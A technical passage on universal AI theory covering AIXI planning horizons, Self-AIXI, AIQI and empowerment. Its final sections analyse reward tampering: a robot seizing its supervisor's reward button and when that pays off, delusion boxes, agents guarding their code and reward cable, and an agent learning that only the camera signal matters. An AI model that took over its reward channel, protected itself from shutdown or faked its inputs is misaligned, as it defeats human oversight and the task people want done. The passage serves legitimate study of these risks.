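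For AIXI, he expects this to hold only approximately, because AIXI doesn't know that it is predicting a sequence. Under some of its hypotheses, its guesses change later bits. Under others, neither guess would have earned a reward, so AIXI can't infer from a wrong guess of 0 that 1 would have been right. The match is exact if every hypothesis is "passive", meaning that the agent's guesses don't affect the sequence.

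Hutter proved that the one-step agent makes only finitely many wrong predictions on any fixed sequence that a program can generate. The number of errors is at most a constant times 2ᴷ, where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program for the sequence. For a 20-bit program, 2ᴷ is about a million, while a pure predictor with the universal prior makes at most about 28 errors. Hutter suspected that the one-step agent's true number of errors grows in proportion to *K*, as the predictor's bound does, partly because he couldn't construct a sequence that caused more.

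This guarantee implies that no program can compute the one-step agent's choices. As in the proof for AIXI, if a program could compute them, another program could use them to make every bit the opposite of the agent's guess, and the agent would never stop making errors. A horizon of one therefore removes AIXI's search through future actions but doesn't make the agent computable.

### How far ahead a discounting agent looks

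Most agents in reinforcement learning fall between the two extremes, with a discount factor above 0 and below 1. Legg and Hutter measure how far such an agent looks ahead with a simple formula for its effective horizon:

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

This gives 20 steps when γ is 0.95 and 1 step when γ is 0, which is the one-step agent.

The formula also gives the total weight of all the steps. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 20. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) mentions that such weights could be justified by supposing that the agent has a probability of 1 − γ of dying at each step. At γ = 0.95, its average lifespan would be 20 steps.

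The limit on this agent's planning isn't as sharp as Legg and Hutter suggest when they say that it won't plan more than about 20 steps ahead. About 36% of the total weight lies beyond the twentieth step. By Kim and Lee's definition, with a tolerance of 0.01, the agent has an effective horizon of 90 steps. A reward of 0.7 counts for about 0.42 if it is ten steps away and about 0.004 if it is a hundred steps away.

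No fixed horizon suits every task. Legg and Hutter note that five steps are enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. Hutter considers the horizon the only significant arbitrary choice in AIXI. In 2003, he wasn't sure whether this choice would turn out to be a central problem for any system that plans or a minor detail once the horizon was long enough.

An agent with an infinite horizon and no discounting can also postpone its reward forever. In another of Hutter's examples, an agent that works for *s* days in a row can then take *s*² days of holiday. It receives a reward of 1 for each day of holiday and 0 for each day of work. If it has 110 days to live, it should work for 10 and take the other 100 off, but if it has 10,100 days, it should work for 100 first. The optimal working period grows with the agent's lifespan, so an agent that lives forever never stops working and gets a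 total reward of 0, the worst possible result.

### Why a two-step horizon can wait forever

A short horizon can also lead to endless postponement if it moves forward with the agent. Lattimore and Hutter demonstrate this with an environment in which the agent can either wait or collect. Waiting pays nothing. Collecting at step *k* pays *k*/(*k* + 1) once and ends all reward. An agent that always counts the next two rewards faces these choices:

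| Current step | Collect now | Wait now, collect at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.800 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.917 |

At every step, the agent expects a larger reward if it waits one more step. At step 1, it plans to collect 2/3 at step 2. At step 2, its horizon includes step 3, when it could collect 3/4, so it waits again. It never collects, so it receives no reward. The same would happen with a sliding horizon of a thousand steps, because the agent would always plan to collect at the last step within its horizon.

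The one-step agent collects a reward of 1/2 immediately, because waiting gives no reward in the current step. An agent whose last step is fixed at 10 waits until then and collects 10/11.

A discounting agent also collects eventually. It waits at step *k* only if the discounted payoff at the next step is larger than the payoff now, which means that

$$\gamma>1-\frac{1}{(k+1)^2}.$$

The right-hand side approaches 1 as *k* grows, so it eventually exceeds any γ below 1. With γ = 0.95, the agent collects 4/5 at step 4. If γ is below 0.75, it collects at step 1, like the one-step agent.

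The two-step agent fails because it is time-inconsistent. An agent is time-consistent if it still wants to take the action it planned whenever it reaches a situation it has planned for. People can be time-inconsistent too. Lattimore and Hutter cite evidence that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 when the choice becomes $100 today or $110 tomorrow.

An agent is time-consistent in every environment exactly when the relative weights it gives any two future steps do not change as those steps get closer. At step 1, the two-step agent gives step 2 a weight of 1 and step 3 a weight of 0. At step 2, it gives both a weight of 1, so its preference between them can change. An agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 gives the two steps weights of 0.9 and 0.81 at first, and 1 and 0.9 one step later, so step 3 has nine-tenths of the weight of step 2 both times.

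If the weights depend only on how far away a reward is, ordinary discounting with a constant γ is the only time-consistent scheme. Other schemes can be consistent if the weights depend on the date of the reward. One uses a fixed lifetime, and another, which Legg and Hutter discuss, weights the reward at step *t* by 1/*t*². At step 10, a reward ten steps away has a quarter of the weight of an immediate one. At step 100, it has 83% of that weight. The agent therefore becomes more patient with age, but the relative weights of any two dates never change. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) recommends a discount function that combines time consistency with a growing effective horizon.

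Strictly speaking, the one-step agent also fails Lattimore and Hutter's test, because it gives step 2 a weight of 0 at step 1 and a weight of 1 at step 2. However, at step 1 it has no preference about what to do at step 2, so it has no plan to abandon. Although it can miss a large reward by ignoring the future, it can't lose one by repeatedly changing its plan for when to collect it.

Sliding horizons are common in practice. Game-playing programs often search a fixed number of moves ahead, and Lattimore and Hutter say that serious inconsistency seems rare among them, presumably because few games have rewards like those in the collect example. They also prove that an agent whose weights are almost consistent loses little by its initial standard, so rounding errors in a discount factor are not a serious problem.

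*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) attributes time inconsistency to bad planning, in which the agent wrongly predicts its own actions. Lattimore and Hutter use game theory to work out what an agent should do if it knows its weights will change, treating its choices at different times as the moves of different players.

In the collect example, a two-step agent that correctly predicts its next choice no longer waits forever. If it expects to wait at step 2, waiting now would earn no reward within its horizon, so it collects 1/2 immediately. If it expects to collect at step 2, it waits and then collects 2/3. Either prediction can be correct, so the two-step horizon alone doesn't determine what the agent does.

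## Agents that plan one step but value the whole future

The agent that keeps waiting for a larger payoff gets nothing because it wrongly predicts its own next choice. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) introduces Self-AIXI, an alternative to AIXI that relies on learning instead of planning. Self-AIXI observes its own actions, learns to predict them, and uses the predictions to estimate how much reward will follow each action it could take now.

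AIXI has to search its tree of possible futures again after every percept, which wastes the work of the previous search. The game-playing programs AlphaZero and MuZero avoid some of this waste by training a network to predict the moves that their search recommends. Catt and colleagues wanted a theoretical account of this method, which engineers had adopted mainly because it worked.

### How Self-AIXI scores an action

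Self-AIXI has the same list of possible environments as AIXI, and their weighted average is the mixture ξ. It also has a list of policies it might be following. The weighted average of these policies, ζ (zeta), is the agent's model of itself. After each action, the agent updates the policy weights the same way it updates the environment weights after a percept, so policies that predict its behaviour well gain weight.

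To score an action, the agent averages over both lists:

$$Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)=\sum_{\pi}\omega(\pi\mid h)\sum_{\nu}w(\nu\mid h)\,Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h,a).$$

Here ω is the weight of policy π, *w* is the weight of environment ν, and the last term is the action-value of *a* for that policy in that environment. The agent takes the action with the highest score, which is the only maximisation in the procedure.

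The safe/try example shows the difference the self-model makes. Five steps remain. Safe always gives a reward of 0.5, and try always gives 0 under hypothesis A (weight 0.8) and 1 under hypothesis B (weight 0.2). Suppose the agent considers two policies for its later actions. A "learner" plays try if try has already given a reward of 1, and otherwise plays safe. A "coin-flipper" chooses at random.

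| First action, then later policy | Total under A | Total under B | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try, then learner | 2 | 5 | 2.6 |
| Try, then coin-flipper | 1 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Safe, then learner | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Safe, then coin-flipper | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.9 |

If the agent gives each policy a weight of 0.5, try scores 2.1 and safe scores 2.2, so it chooses safe. Suppose instead that it had first taken two actions in an earlier task, and that the learner had given each a probability of 1 and the coin-flipper a probability of 1/2. The learner's weight would have risen from 0.5 to 0.67 and then to 0.8. Try would then score 2.4 and safe 2.38, so the agent would choose try.

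AIXI values trying at 2.6 from the start because it assumes it will take the best action at every later step, whereas Self-AIXI has to learn from its past behavior that it uses information well.

The difference between these agents and the one-step agent lies in what they add to the expected reward of the current step:

| Agent | What it adds to the current reward |
|---|---|
| AIXI | The discounted value of acting as well as possible later |
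| Self-AIXI | The discounted value of acting as it predicts it will |
| One-step agent | Nothing |

Self-AIXI is therefore not myopic. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away has 37% of the weight of an immediate one, provided the agent expects to take the actions that lead to it. If γ were 0, the self-model would no longer matter and Self-AIXI would become the one-step agent.

Self-AIXI chooses an action that scores at least as well as the average action its self-model predicts, since a maximum can't be lower than an average. The agent therefore tends to act slightly better than the self-model predicted. The self-model then learns to predict the improved behaviour, which raises the estimates of later value, and the agent's next choice improves on those estimates. Catt and colleagues also see a safety advantage in being able to examine the self-model separately from the agent's beliefs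 about the world, but they add that this advantage disappears if the self-model is a black box, such as a large neural network.

### When Self-AIXI converges to AIXI

Catt and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI comes to perform as well as AIXI. More precisely, the difference between the highest value that any policy could have under the mixture ξ and the value of Self-AIXI's own policy, averaged over the histories that Self-AIXI produces in its true environment, shrinks to zero.

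A Bayesian self-model learns to predict the agent's actions if the agent's true policy is among the policies it considers. Once the predictions are accurate, the agent can gain little by departing from them for a single step, because it would already be taking any much better action and the self-model would have learned to expect it. A policy that no single change of action can improve, in any situation, is optimal over the whole future, so by this argument one-step maximisation would be enough.

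The words "in any situation" are a problem because the agent learns about its behaviour only in situations it reaches, while the value of an action it never takes depends on how it would behave afterwards. Catt and colleagues solve this with an assumption they call "sensible off-policy". In their proof, the agent's shortfall is the best possible value minus the value of behaving as the self-model predicts. The assumption is that, on average, the shortfall after the action that leads to the largest shortfall is less than 1/γ times the shortfall after the agent's usual action. The first shortfall can therefore be at most about 11% larger than the second when γ = 0.9, and about 1% larger when γ = 0.99. They conjecture, but don't prove, that Self-AIXI meets this condition except in some exotic cases.

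They also show that Self-AIXI is self-optimising under conditions like those for AIXI, provided that acting as the self-model predicts is eventually about as good as following policies that approach the optimum. They had not found interesting classes of environments and policies that meet all these conditions.

Catt and colleagues tested a more limited idea in their experiments by modifying the AIXI approximation MC-AIXI-CTW. The original program fills in its own later actions at random beyond the part of the tree it has searched. The modified program predicts those actions from its past behaviour instead. Each program ran once for 10,000 steps in five small environments, with 500 simulations per decision. The table gives the average reward per step over the last 2,000 steps.

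| Environment | Random later actions | Predicted later actions |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese Maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4×4 Grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Kuhn poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |

Catt and colleagues count the first three as wins for self-prediction and the other two as equal. We can't tell from single runs how much of a difference is luck, though the difference in Cheese Maze is large. Both programs still search a tree, so neither is a pure one-step planner. The results suggest that an agent with little data and computing time does better with learned guesses about its later actions than with random ones. The original program can also reach optimal performance in these environments with more data and computing time.

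### Sink or swim

Wyeth (2025) objects in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* that the "sensible off-policy" assumption is inscrutable and "essentially assumes the conclusion". He gives a counterexample called "sink or swim", which he credits to a researcher writing as Diffractor. An agent wants to get from one island to another. It is an excellent swimmer, so the best plan is to jump in and swim across. Once in the water, it could also choose to sink.

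Suppose γ is 0.9 and staying on the first island gives a reward of 0.5 per step, which is worth 5 in total. Jumping gives 0 for one step. After that, swimming gives 1 per step forever, which is worth 10 once the agent is in the water, while sinking gives 0 forever. AIXI assumes that it will swim, so it values jumping at 0.9 × 10 = 9 and jumps.

If a Self-AIXI agent's self-model gives equal probability to swimming and sinking, the agent values jumping at only 4.5 and stays on the island. This undervalues jumping, because once in the water the agent would compare 10 for swimming with 0 for sinking, and swim. But it can't learn this by staying on the island. Policies that would swim and policies that would sink both predict that it stays, so their relative weights don't change.

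The assumption fails here, as it should. After a jump, the best possible value is 10 and the self-model predicts 5, a shortfall of 5. After another step on the island, the best possible value is 9 and the self-model again predicts 5, a shortfall of 4. The first shortfall is 25% larger than the second, but the assumption allows only 11%. To satisfy the assumption, the agent would already have to be fairly confident that it would swim, and it has no way of finding out whether it would.

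AIXI can also fail to explore, but only because it is uncertain about its environment. Wyeth finds the failure more jarring here because the agent knows everything about its environment and doubts only itself. A designer could prevent this failure by making the agent plan all its later actions, as AIXI does, but then the agent could not learn that something might interfere with those actions.

### Finding room for the agent in its own hypotheses

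Wyeth also objects that Catt and colleagues require Self-AIXI's policy to be on its own list of policies but give no example of a list that contains it. This requirement is the grain-of-truth condition applied to the agent itself. It is hard to meet because the policy depends on the self-model, which in turn depends on the list.

Catt and colleagues point out that one can always add the mixture environment ξ to the list of environments. This works because adding an average to the things it averages leaves the average unchanged. But Self-AIXI's policy maximises against the self-model instead of copying it. Adding that policy to the list of policies changes the self-model, and the best action may change with it, so the agent may no longer follow the policy that was added. Listing all computable policies doesn't help either, because an agent that averages over all of them is generally not computable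 itself.

A reflective oracle solves this problem in theory. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can settle. A reflective oracle answers questions about the behaviour of programs that can themselves consult the oracle. A program could query the oracle about whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0, then do the opposite of the answer, which seems to create a contradiction. The oracle avoids this by answering at random in such borderline cases. If it answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, and neither answer is wrong.

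Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used a reflective oracle to construct reflective AIXI, whose hypotheses are programs with access to the oracle. The agent is itself such a program, so it can appear in its own hypotheses and in those of other agents like it. According to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, a reflective oracle also easily supplies a suitable list of policies for Self-AIXI. Having its true policy on the list doesn't make Self-AIXI jump into the water, however. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, but an agent that uses one still needs unlimited computing power.

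### Predicting actions and percepts together

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* examines "Joint AIXI", a more direct way to put an agent inside its world. Joint AIXI treats the whole sequence of actions and percepts as the output of a single unknown program. It plans all its later actions as AIXI does, but unlike AIXI, it treats its past actions as evidence about the program that produces its percepts.

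Without a reflective oracle, this can spoil the agent's predictions, even in a trivial environment that repeats each action back as the next percept. AIXI's mixture gives the true percepts at least some fixed positive probability whatever the agent does, but for joint AIXI, some sequence of actions drives that probability to zero. Rescaling the agent's probabilities so that they add up to 1 at every step lets it learn any deterministic computable environment. It is unknown whether the same is true of random ones, or whether joint AIXI would ever choose the actions that cause the failure.

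Wyeth's "self-reflective AIXI" also predicts actions and percepts together, but it uses a reflective oracle and compares only the actions available at the current step. It evaluates each action by its expected discounted reward, given the agent's history and the fact that it takes that action. Since the program that chooses the agent's actions is now among its hypotheses, the usual theorems about Bayesian learning apply to the sequence of actions and percepts that actually occurs.

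The advantage appears when the environment can change what the agent does. Suppose a robot is cleaning up after a nuclear accident, and radiation in one room sometimes flips bits in its memory, making it misbehave. Working properly in the room is worth 1, misbehaving there is worth 0, and working elsewhere is worth 0.5. If the robot misbehaves on 70% of its visits, a visit is worth 0.3 on average. AIXI doesn't predict its later actions, so it keeps returning to the room, planning to work properly. Self-reflective AIXI can learn from its record that it often misbehaves there, and stay out.

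Uncertainty about its later actions hurts an agent in the sink or swim example but protects the robot in the radiation example. AIXI assumes it will always act as planned, which works in sink or swim but fails in the radiation example.

Wyeth shows that self-reflective AIXI still makes the best choice if random noise sometimes replaces its chosen action with another. But if a fault always swaps two actions, the agent selects the one it wants and gets the other. An earlier design by Wyeth and Hutter, now called "hardened AIXI", recalculates which actions it originally chose and treats the fault as part of the environment, so it can learn to compensate. Wyeth accepts self-reflective AIXI's limitation because he thinks a decision theory should identify the action an agent wants when it has control.

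Predicting actions and percepts together can also lead similar agents to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues consider a prisoner's dilemma between two identical copies of an AI agent. Each copy does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both defect. An agent that treats its choice as separate from the world defects, but one that predicts actions and percepts together can take its own cooperation as evidence that its copy will cooperate too, and so can prefer to cooperate.

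Wyeth argues that, with a reflective oracle, separate and joint beliefs differ less than they seem to, because the probabilities the two kinds of agent give to any history differ by at most a constant factor. He says self-reflective AIXI can learn that it isn't embedded in its environment, and Self-AIXI can learn, approximately, that it is embedded.

### Why self-trust isn't enough

Wyeth tried to replace "sensible off-policy" with a clearer condition. He proposed that in a deterministic environment, self-reflective AIXI is nearly optimal if it is nearly certain how the environment works and nearly certain that it will keep choosing actions by its own one-step rule. He has since marked this theorem as "currently broken", because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it never takes, which the proof doesn't account for. He thinks a special kind of oracle might repair the theorem,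 but doesn't believe it is true as stated.

Sink or swim can illustrate the gap. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that it follows its own rule, and that following the rule means staying on the island. It gives the remaining 1% to the hypothesis that it is the kind of agent that jumps in and sinks. To evaluate jumping, the agent has to suppose that it jumps. Only the 1% hypothesis predicted a jump, so under that supposition the hypothesis becomes certain, and jumping looks worthless. The agent therefore stays, which confirms its belief about the rule. The result would be the same if the 1% were one in a million.

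Whether this happens in Self-AIXI depends on whether the agent updates its self-model on the action it is considering. Wyeth notes that Catt and colleagues are inconsistent about this. In the formula above, the agent does not update. If it did, then in the safe/try example, supposing that it tries first would rule out the learner, which never tries first. Only the coin-flipper would remain, so trying would score 1.6 however well the agent knew itself.

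### Learning returns without a model of the environment

Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI ("Universal AI with Q-Induction"), has no model of its environment. It directly predicts the return that will follow each action, without predicting the percepts in between, and takes the action with the highest predicted return. Most practical reinforcement learning is "model-free" in this sense, but all earlier agents with comparable optimality proofs used a model.

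An agent learns its return only after the rewards have arrived. If AIQI adds up three rewards at a time, then at step 10 it doesn't know the return from step 9, which includes the reward at step 11. AIQI avoids this problem by learning from returns that are far enough apart. With a spacing of four steps, its prediction at step 13 uses the returns from steps 1, 5 and 9, all of which are complete by then. At step 14, a second predictor uses the returns from steps 2, 6 and 10, and four predictors take turns in this way. A small fraction of the time, the agent ignores the predictors and acts at random.

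Kim and Lee proved that, with suitable settings, AIQI's value eventually stays within any chosen margin ε of the best possible value, with probability 1, in every environment of a given class. For a margin of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, with γ = 0.9, the following settings meet their conditions:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Share of steps with a random action | 1 in 1,000 |
| Number of rewards in each return | 66 |
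| Precision of each return | 0.001 |
| Spacing between the returns a predictor uses | 104 steps |

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic agent, including AIXI, can have such a guarantee across all computable environments. AIQI can do better because it takes random actions.

The main condition is again a grain of truth, meaning that each of AIQI's predictors must have the true probabilities of AIQI's future returns among its hypotheses. Those returns depend on AIQI's later actions, which depend on its predictors, so the self-reference remains even without a model of the environment. Kim and Lee also use a reflective oracle to show that the condition can hold. If several AIQI agents that meet the conditions interact, they approach an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could gain more than a small amount by changing only its own policy.

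The guarantee covers only an agent that learns from its own behaviour. Kim and Lee show this with a task made up of short episodes. The agent gets a reward of 1 if it presses button 1 at every step of an episode. If it starts with button 1 and later presses another, it gets 0. If it starts with any other button, it gets a small reward, say 0.3. Suppose AIQI learns by watching a careless demonstrator who, after starting with button 1, completes the sequence only 15% of the time. AIQI values starting with button 1 at 0.15 and any other start at 0.3, so it starts with another button. AIXI would work out the reward for each sequence and press button 1 throughout. AIQI makes the same mistake as the agent on the island, except that its low expectations come from somebody else's behaviour.

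### How random exploration repairs the proof

Kim and Lee also apply their method to Self-AIXI. Their version usually takes the highest-scoring action, but takes a random action with a small probability τ. They still assume that the true environment is on the agent's list of environments and that the exploring agent's policy is on its list of policies, but they no longer need the "sensible off-policy" assumption. They conclude that the agent's value eventually stays within ε of the best possible value in the true environment, where the smallest achievable ε depends on τ.

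Random actions help because they leave no course of action untested. If the agent has two actions and τ is 0.001, it takes each with a probability of at least 0.0005 at every step. Any short detour therefore has a real chance of happening, and Bayesian learning eventually removes serious errors about what would follow it. In sink or swim, the agent falls into the water by accident after about 2,000 steps on average, and then swims with a probability of 0.9995.

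The guarantee doesn't usefully limit how long the agent can take to start behaving well. A particular detour of five actions has a probability of at least 0.0005⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. The proof requires the agent's overall prediction error to be small compared with the probability of much longer detours. For AIQI with the settings in the table and two actions, the error has to fall below about 10⁻¹²⁹. An agent might behave well long before its error is that small, but the theorem doesn't show that it will.

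Random exploration is also dangerous. If the water had a current that drowned every swimmer, the same rule would sooner or later make the agent swim, even if the agent knew about the current. The agent would still count as optimal, like any agent in a hell it can't escape.

### Whether Self-AIXI has a drive to gain control

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, claim that Self-AIXI seeks power for its own sake as well as for the reward that power can bring. They base this on empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next. A robot at a junction that can reliably reach any of four different places has an empowerment of 2 bits, since two yes-or-no choices select one of four outcomes. A robot in a locked room where its actions change nothing has an empowerment of 0.

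Their argument concerns a term that measures how far Self-AIXI's self-model is from the optimal policy. They describe it as an established part of Self-AIXI and show that it also appears in a formula for "variational empowerment", an approximation of empowerment. As the agent learns, the distance shrinks to zero and variational empowerment reaches its maximum. They conclude that universal agents naturally seek situations that give them many options.

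The original Self-AIXI, as Catt and colleagues define it, has no such term and chooses the action with the highest *Q*. Hayashi and Takahashi add the term, multiplied by a coefficient λ, and acknowledge that setting λ to 0 produces the original agent. To use their rule, the agent would also have to know the optimal policy, which is what it is trying to learn.

The added term doesn't clearly do what they intend. Suppose the optimal policy takes an action 90% of the time, while the self-model gives that action a probability of 10%. With a positive λ, their rule lowers the action's score by 2.2λ. If there is only one other action, its score rises by the same amount, so the rule pushes the agent away from the optimal policy. A negative λ would push the agent toward it, but they describe λ as positive in one place in their appendix and negative in another.

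Even with the sign corrected, the conclusion about power doesn't follow. In their formula, variational empowerment equals true empowerment minus the distance between the self-model and the optimal policy. Reducing the distance makes the approximation more accurate but doesn't give the agent more options. A robot in a locked room could have a perfect self-model and still have a variational empowerment of 0, the maximum possible in its situation.

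Hayashi and Takahashi compare two hypothetical regions that give the same short-term reward, one of which offers more control. They say an agent interested only in reward might be indifferent between them, while an agent that seeks empowerment would prefer the one with more control. Self-AIXI also counts long-term reward, so it prefers the region with more control if it expects to use that control to get more reward later, and is otherwise indifferent. It values control, including control of its reward channel, only for the reward it expects that control to bring.

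## Why AIXI gains from controlling its own reward

AIXI gains from controlling its reward channel whenever it expects this to bring more total reward than doing the task. The equation it uses to choose actions adds up the rewards it expects to receive, with no term for how each reward comes about.

Take the robot whose supervisor presses a button for every delivered parcel. Suppose the robot could also take the button and press it itself. Each reward is 0 or 1, so the expected reward at any step is the probability of a press at that step. If only one of the two holds the button at a time, the probabilities simply add:

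$$Q(h,a)=\sum_{i=k}^{m}\Big[P(\text{supervisor presses at } i\mid h,a)+P(\text{robot presses at } i\mid h,a)\Big]$$

Both probabilities are conditional on the robot acting as well as possible after action *a*. Increasing either by 0.1 raises the action's score by 0.1.

Interference usually has drawbacks, and the equation includes those too. Suppose the robot receives an average reward of 0.8 per step for delivering parcels, because the supervisor misses some of them. Seizing the button would take three steps without reward and succeed 90% of the time. If the attempt succeeds, the robot presses the button at every later step. If the attempt fails, people switch the robot off and it receives no more reward.

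| Steps left | Keep delivering | Take the button now |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.0 | 6.3 |
| 27 | 21.6 | 21.6 |
| 100 | 80.0 | 87.3 |
| 1,000 | 800.0 | 897.3 |

AIXI takes the button when it has more than 27 steps left. An agent with no last step that discounts future reward by a factor of γ per step would do the same if γ were above about 0.96.

If the chance of success were 80% or lower, neither agent would ever try to hack its reward system. Hutter's guess that AIXI wouldn't do so is therefore right for methods this risky, but not for safer ones when enough steps remain.

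The robot gains from pressing its own reward button when the task earns it less than the maximum reward. If it already earned the maximum of 1 at every step, pressing the button would add nothing, though it might still gain by protecting the button from anyone who could later take it away.

### The task path and the tampering path

Everitt and colleagues represent such situations with a causal influence diagram, a drawing of what can affect what. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means that one thing may directly affect another. A dotted arrow from a piece of information to a decision means that the agent has that information when it makes the decision.

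In the diagram for a reward function that the agent can alter, two paths lead from the agent's first action to its next reward. The task path goes through the next state of the world, and the tampering path goes through the reward function used at the next step. For the robot, the task path goes through a delivered parcel, and the tampering path goes through a change in what counts as a delivery. In a separate diagram for corrupted input, the tampering path goes from the action to the way the camera represents the world, then to the observation and the reward.

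Everitt and colleagues say an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its reward. This is possible only if the event lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to one of its rewards. The path may include dotted arrows, because a change in what the agent knows can change what it does later. We can therefore use the diagram to rule out a reason to tamper, but not to prove that one exists, because an arrow shows only that an effect is possible, and whether the agent has a reason to tamper depends on the size of the effects.

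Their grid world shows how the effects can favour tampering. Its reward function starts with the wrong settings: +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond in the goal area. The settings switch to the intended values if the agent walks over the user's tile. Suppose there are two rocks and one diamond that all fit in the goal area.

| What the agent does about the settings | Best contents of the goal area | Reward per step |
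|---|---|---|
| Lets the user correct them | The diamond | 1 |
| Walks around the user | Both rocks | 2 |
| Avoids the user and flips the diamond setting to +1 | Both rocks and the diamond | 3 |

The user wants diamonds in the goal area and cares little about the settings themselves, so only the task path helps them. But the agent gets the most reward by also using the tampering path.

Everitt and colleagues mention some real ways an agent could control its own reward. In the 1950s, experimenters put electrodes in the pleasure centres of rats' brains, and the rats pressed a button to stimulate themselves so eagerly that they forgot to eat and sleep. Some versions of a Super Mario game contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular moves. A capable game-playing agent could use this bug to set its own score.

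An agent that fakes the input to its reward function can lose information about the world. If the agent and the reward function use the same camera, covering the lens with pictures of diamonds also blocks the agent's view. An agent with a separate camera could cover the reward function's camera with the pictures and still see through its own.

### What four agents do with a delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) considers an agent with complete control over its input. Every observation from the rest of the world reaches the agent through a "delusion box", which the agent can reprogram at each step to change what comes out. At first, the box leaves observations unaltered. The rest of the world can't see the box's program.

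Four agents built like AIXI are each given the box. All four consider computable environments and plan ahead, but they try to maximise different things.

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in its observations | Sets the reward to 1 permanently |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, judged by its observations, as soon as possible | Shows itself the observations that count as success |
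| Prediction-seeking | The number of observations it predicts correctly | Produces a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | How many possible environments it has ruled out by a distant future step | Avoids using it consistently |

The reward-seeking agent includes AIXI as a special case. Ring and Orseau calculate how confident it has to be that the box exists before it will use it. Let *P* be the probability that the box exists and *r̄* the average reward the agent expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least *P*. Leaving it alone is worth at most *P r̄* + (1 − *P*), even if the agent would get full reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box once

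$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If AIXI otherwise expects a reward of 0.5 per step, a 67% probability that the box is there is enough for it to try using it, and if it expects 0.9, 91% is enough. These figures are upper limits on the probability needed, because they assume the worst outcome from trying to use a box that isn't there.

The goal-seeking agent can need much less confidence that the box exists, because each step of delay halves the value it places on success. If reaching the goal takes ten steps in the world and faking it takes three observations, the agent uses the box when the probability that it exists is above 1 in 128.

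The prediction-seeking agent uses the box because a sequence it has written itself is easier to predict than the real world. The knowledge-seeking agent avoids using the box constantly for the same reason. It can't learn from its own sequence which of the many possible worlds lies behind the box, so it learns more by observing the real one.

These results are less firm than theorems. Ring and Orseau present them as "statements" supported by "arguments", and their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent uses an ideal version that already knows its environment. They also assume that the other agents have explored enough to believe the box exists. AIXI can stop exploring early, so it might never discover the box.

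The reward-seeking agent can still observe the world, because it only has to replace the reward part of its observation. Ring and Orseau compare its behaviour to drug use, but note that the agent can still reason. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the rest of their observations too, so they can no longer observe the world.

### Why control of reward leads to self-preservation

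An agent that receives full reward from the box can lose that reward only if something stops the agent from using the box. Ring and Orseau therefore also place the agent's code inside the world, where the environment can read and rewrite it. They compare the four agents with a "survival agent", which gets a utility of 1 at each step if its code is still the original and 0 otherwise.

In the simplest case, the reward-seeking agent's code can change only into a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the box output a reward of 0. Until that happens, the agent can give itself a reward of 1 at each step. Its total reward is then the number of steps its original code survives, so the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like the best survival agent. It continues to study the outside world, but only to find and avoid threats to its code.

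The goal-seeking agent has a harder choice, because faking its observations stops it from watching for danger. Ring and Orseau suggest that it might first find somewhere safe to use the box, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. Similarly, the prediction-seeking agent has to learn about the world to live longer, but new information causes prediction errors. The knowledge-seeking agent also tries to survive, but only so that it can keep learning.

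Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Their analysis supports the narrower claim that such an agent has no lasting use for the delusion box. The agent would do a task such as delivering parcels only if doing so taught it something.

The survival result doesn't apply directly to AIXI, which assumes that nothing can overwrite its policy. But AIXI can predict that somebody will cut the cable that carries its reward, and that its reward will then fall to 0. So it has a reason to protect the cable, even though it has no concept of its own code.

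### How an agent could learn that only the signal matters

Ring and Orseau assume the agent already knows about the box. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), by Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne, explains how an agent could find out for itself. Cohen goes through the argument in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

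He begins by assuming away the difficulty of measuring what people want. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is. A camera points at the display, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards in at least two ways:

- Under the distal hypothesis, the reward equals the number on the box.
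- Under the proximal hypothesis, the reward equals the number that the camera sees.

Both hypotheses predict every reward correctly as long as nothing comes between the camera and the box. To tell them apart, the agent can hold a card with a different number in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.6 and the card shows 1, the distal hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.6 and the proximal hypothesis predicts 1. The agent receives 1, which rules out the distal hypothesis.

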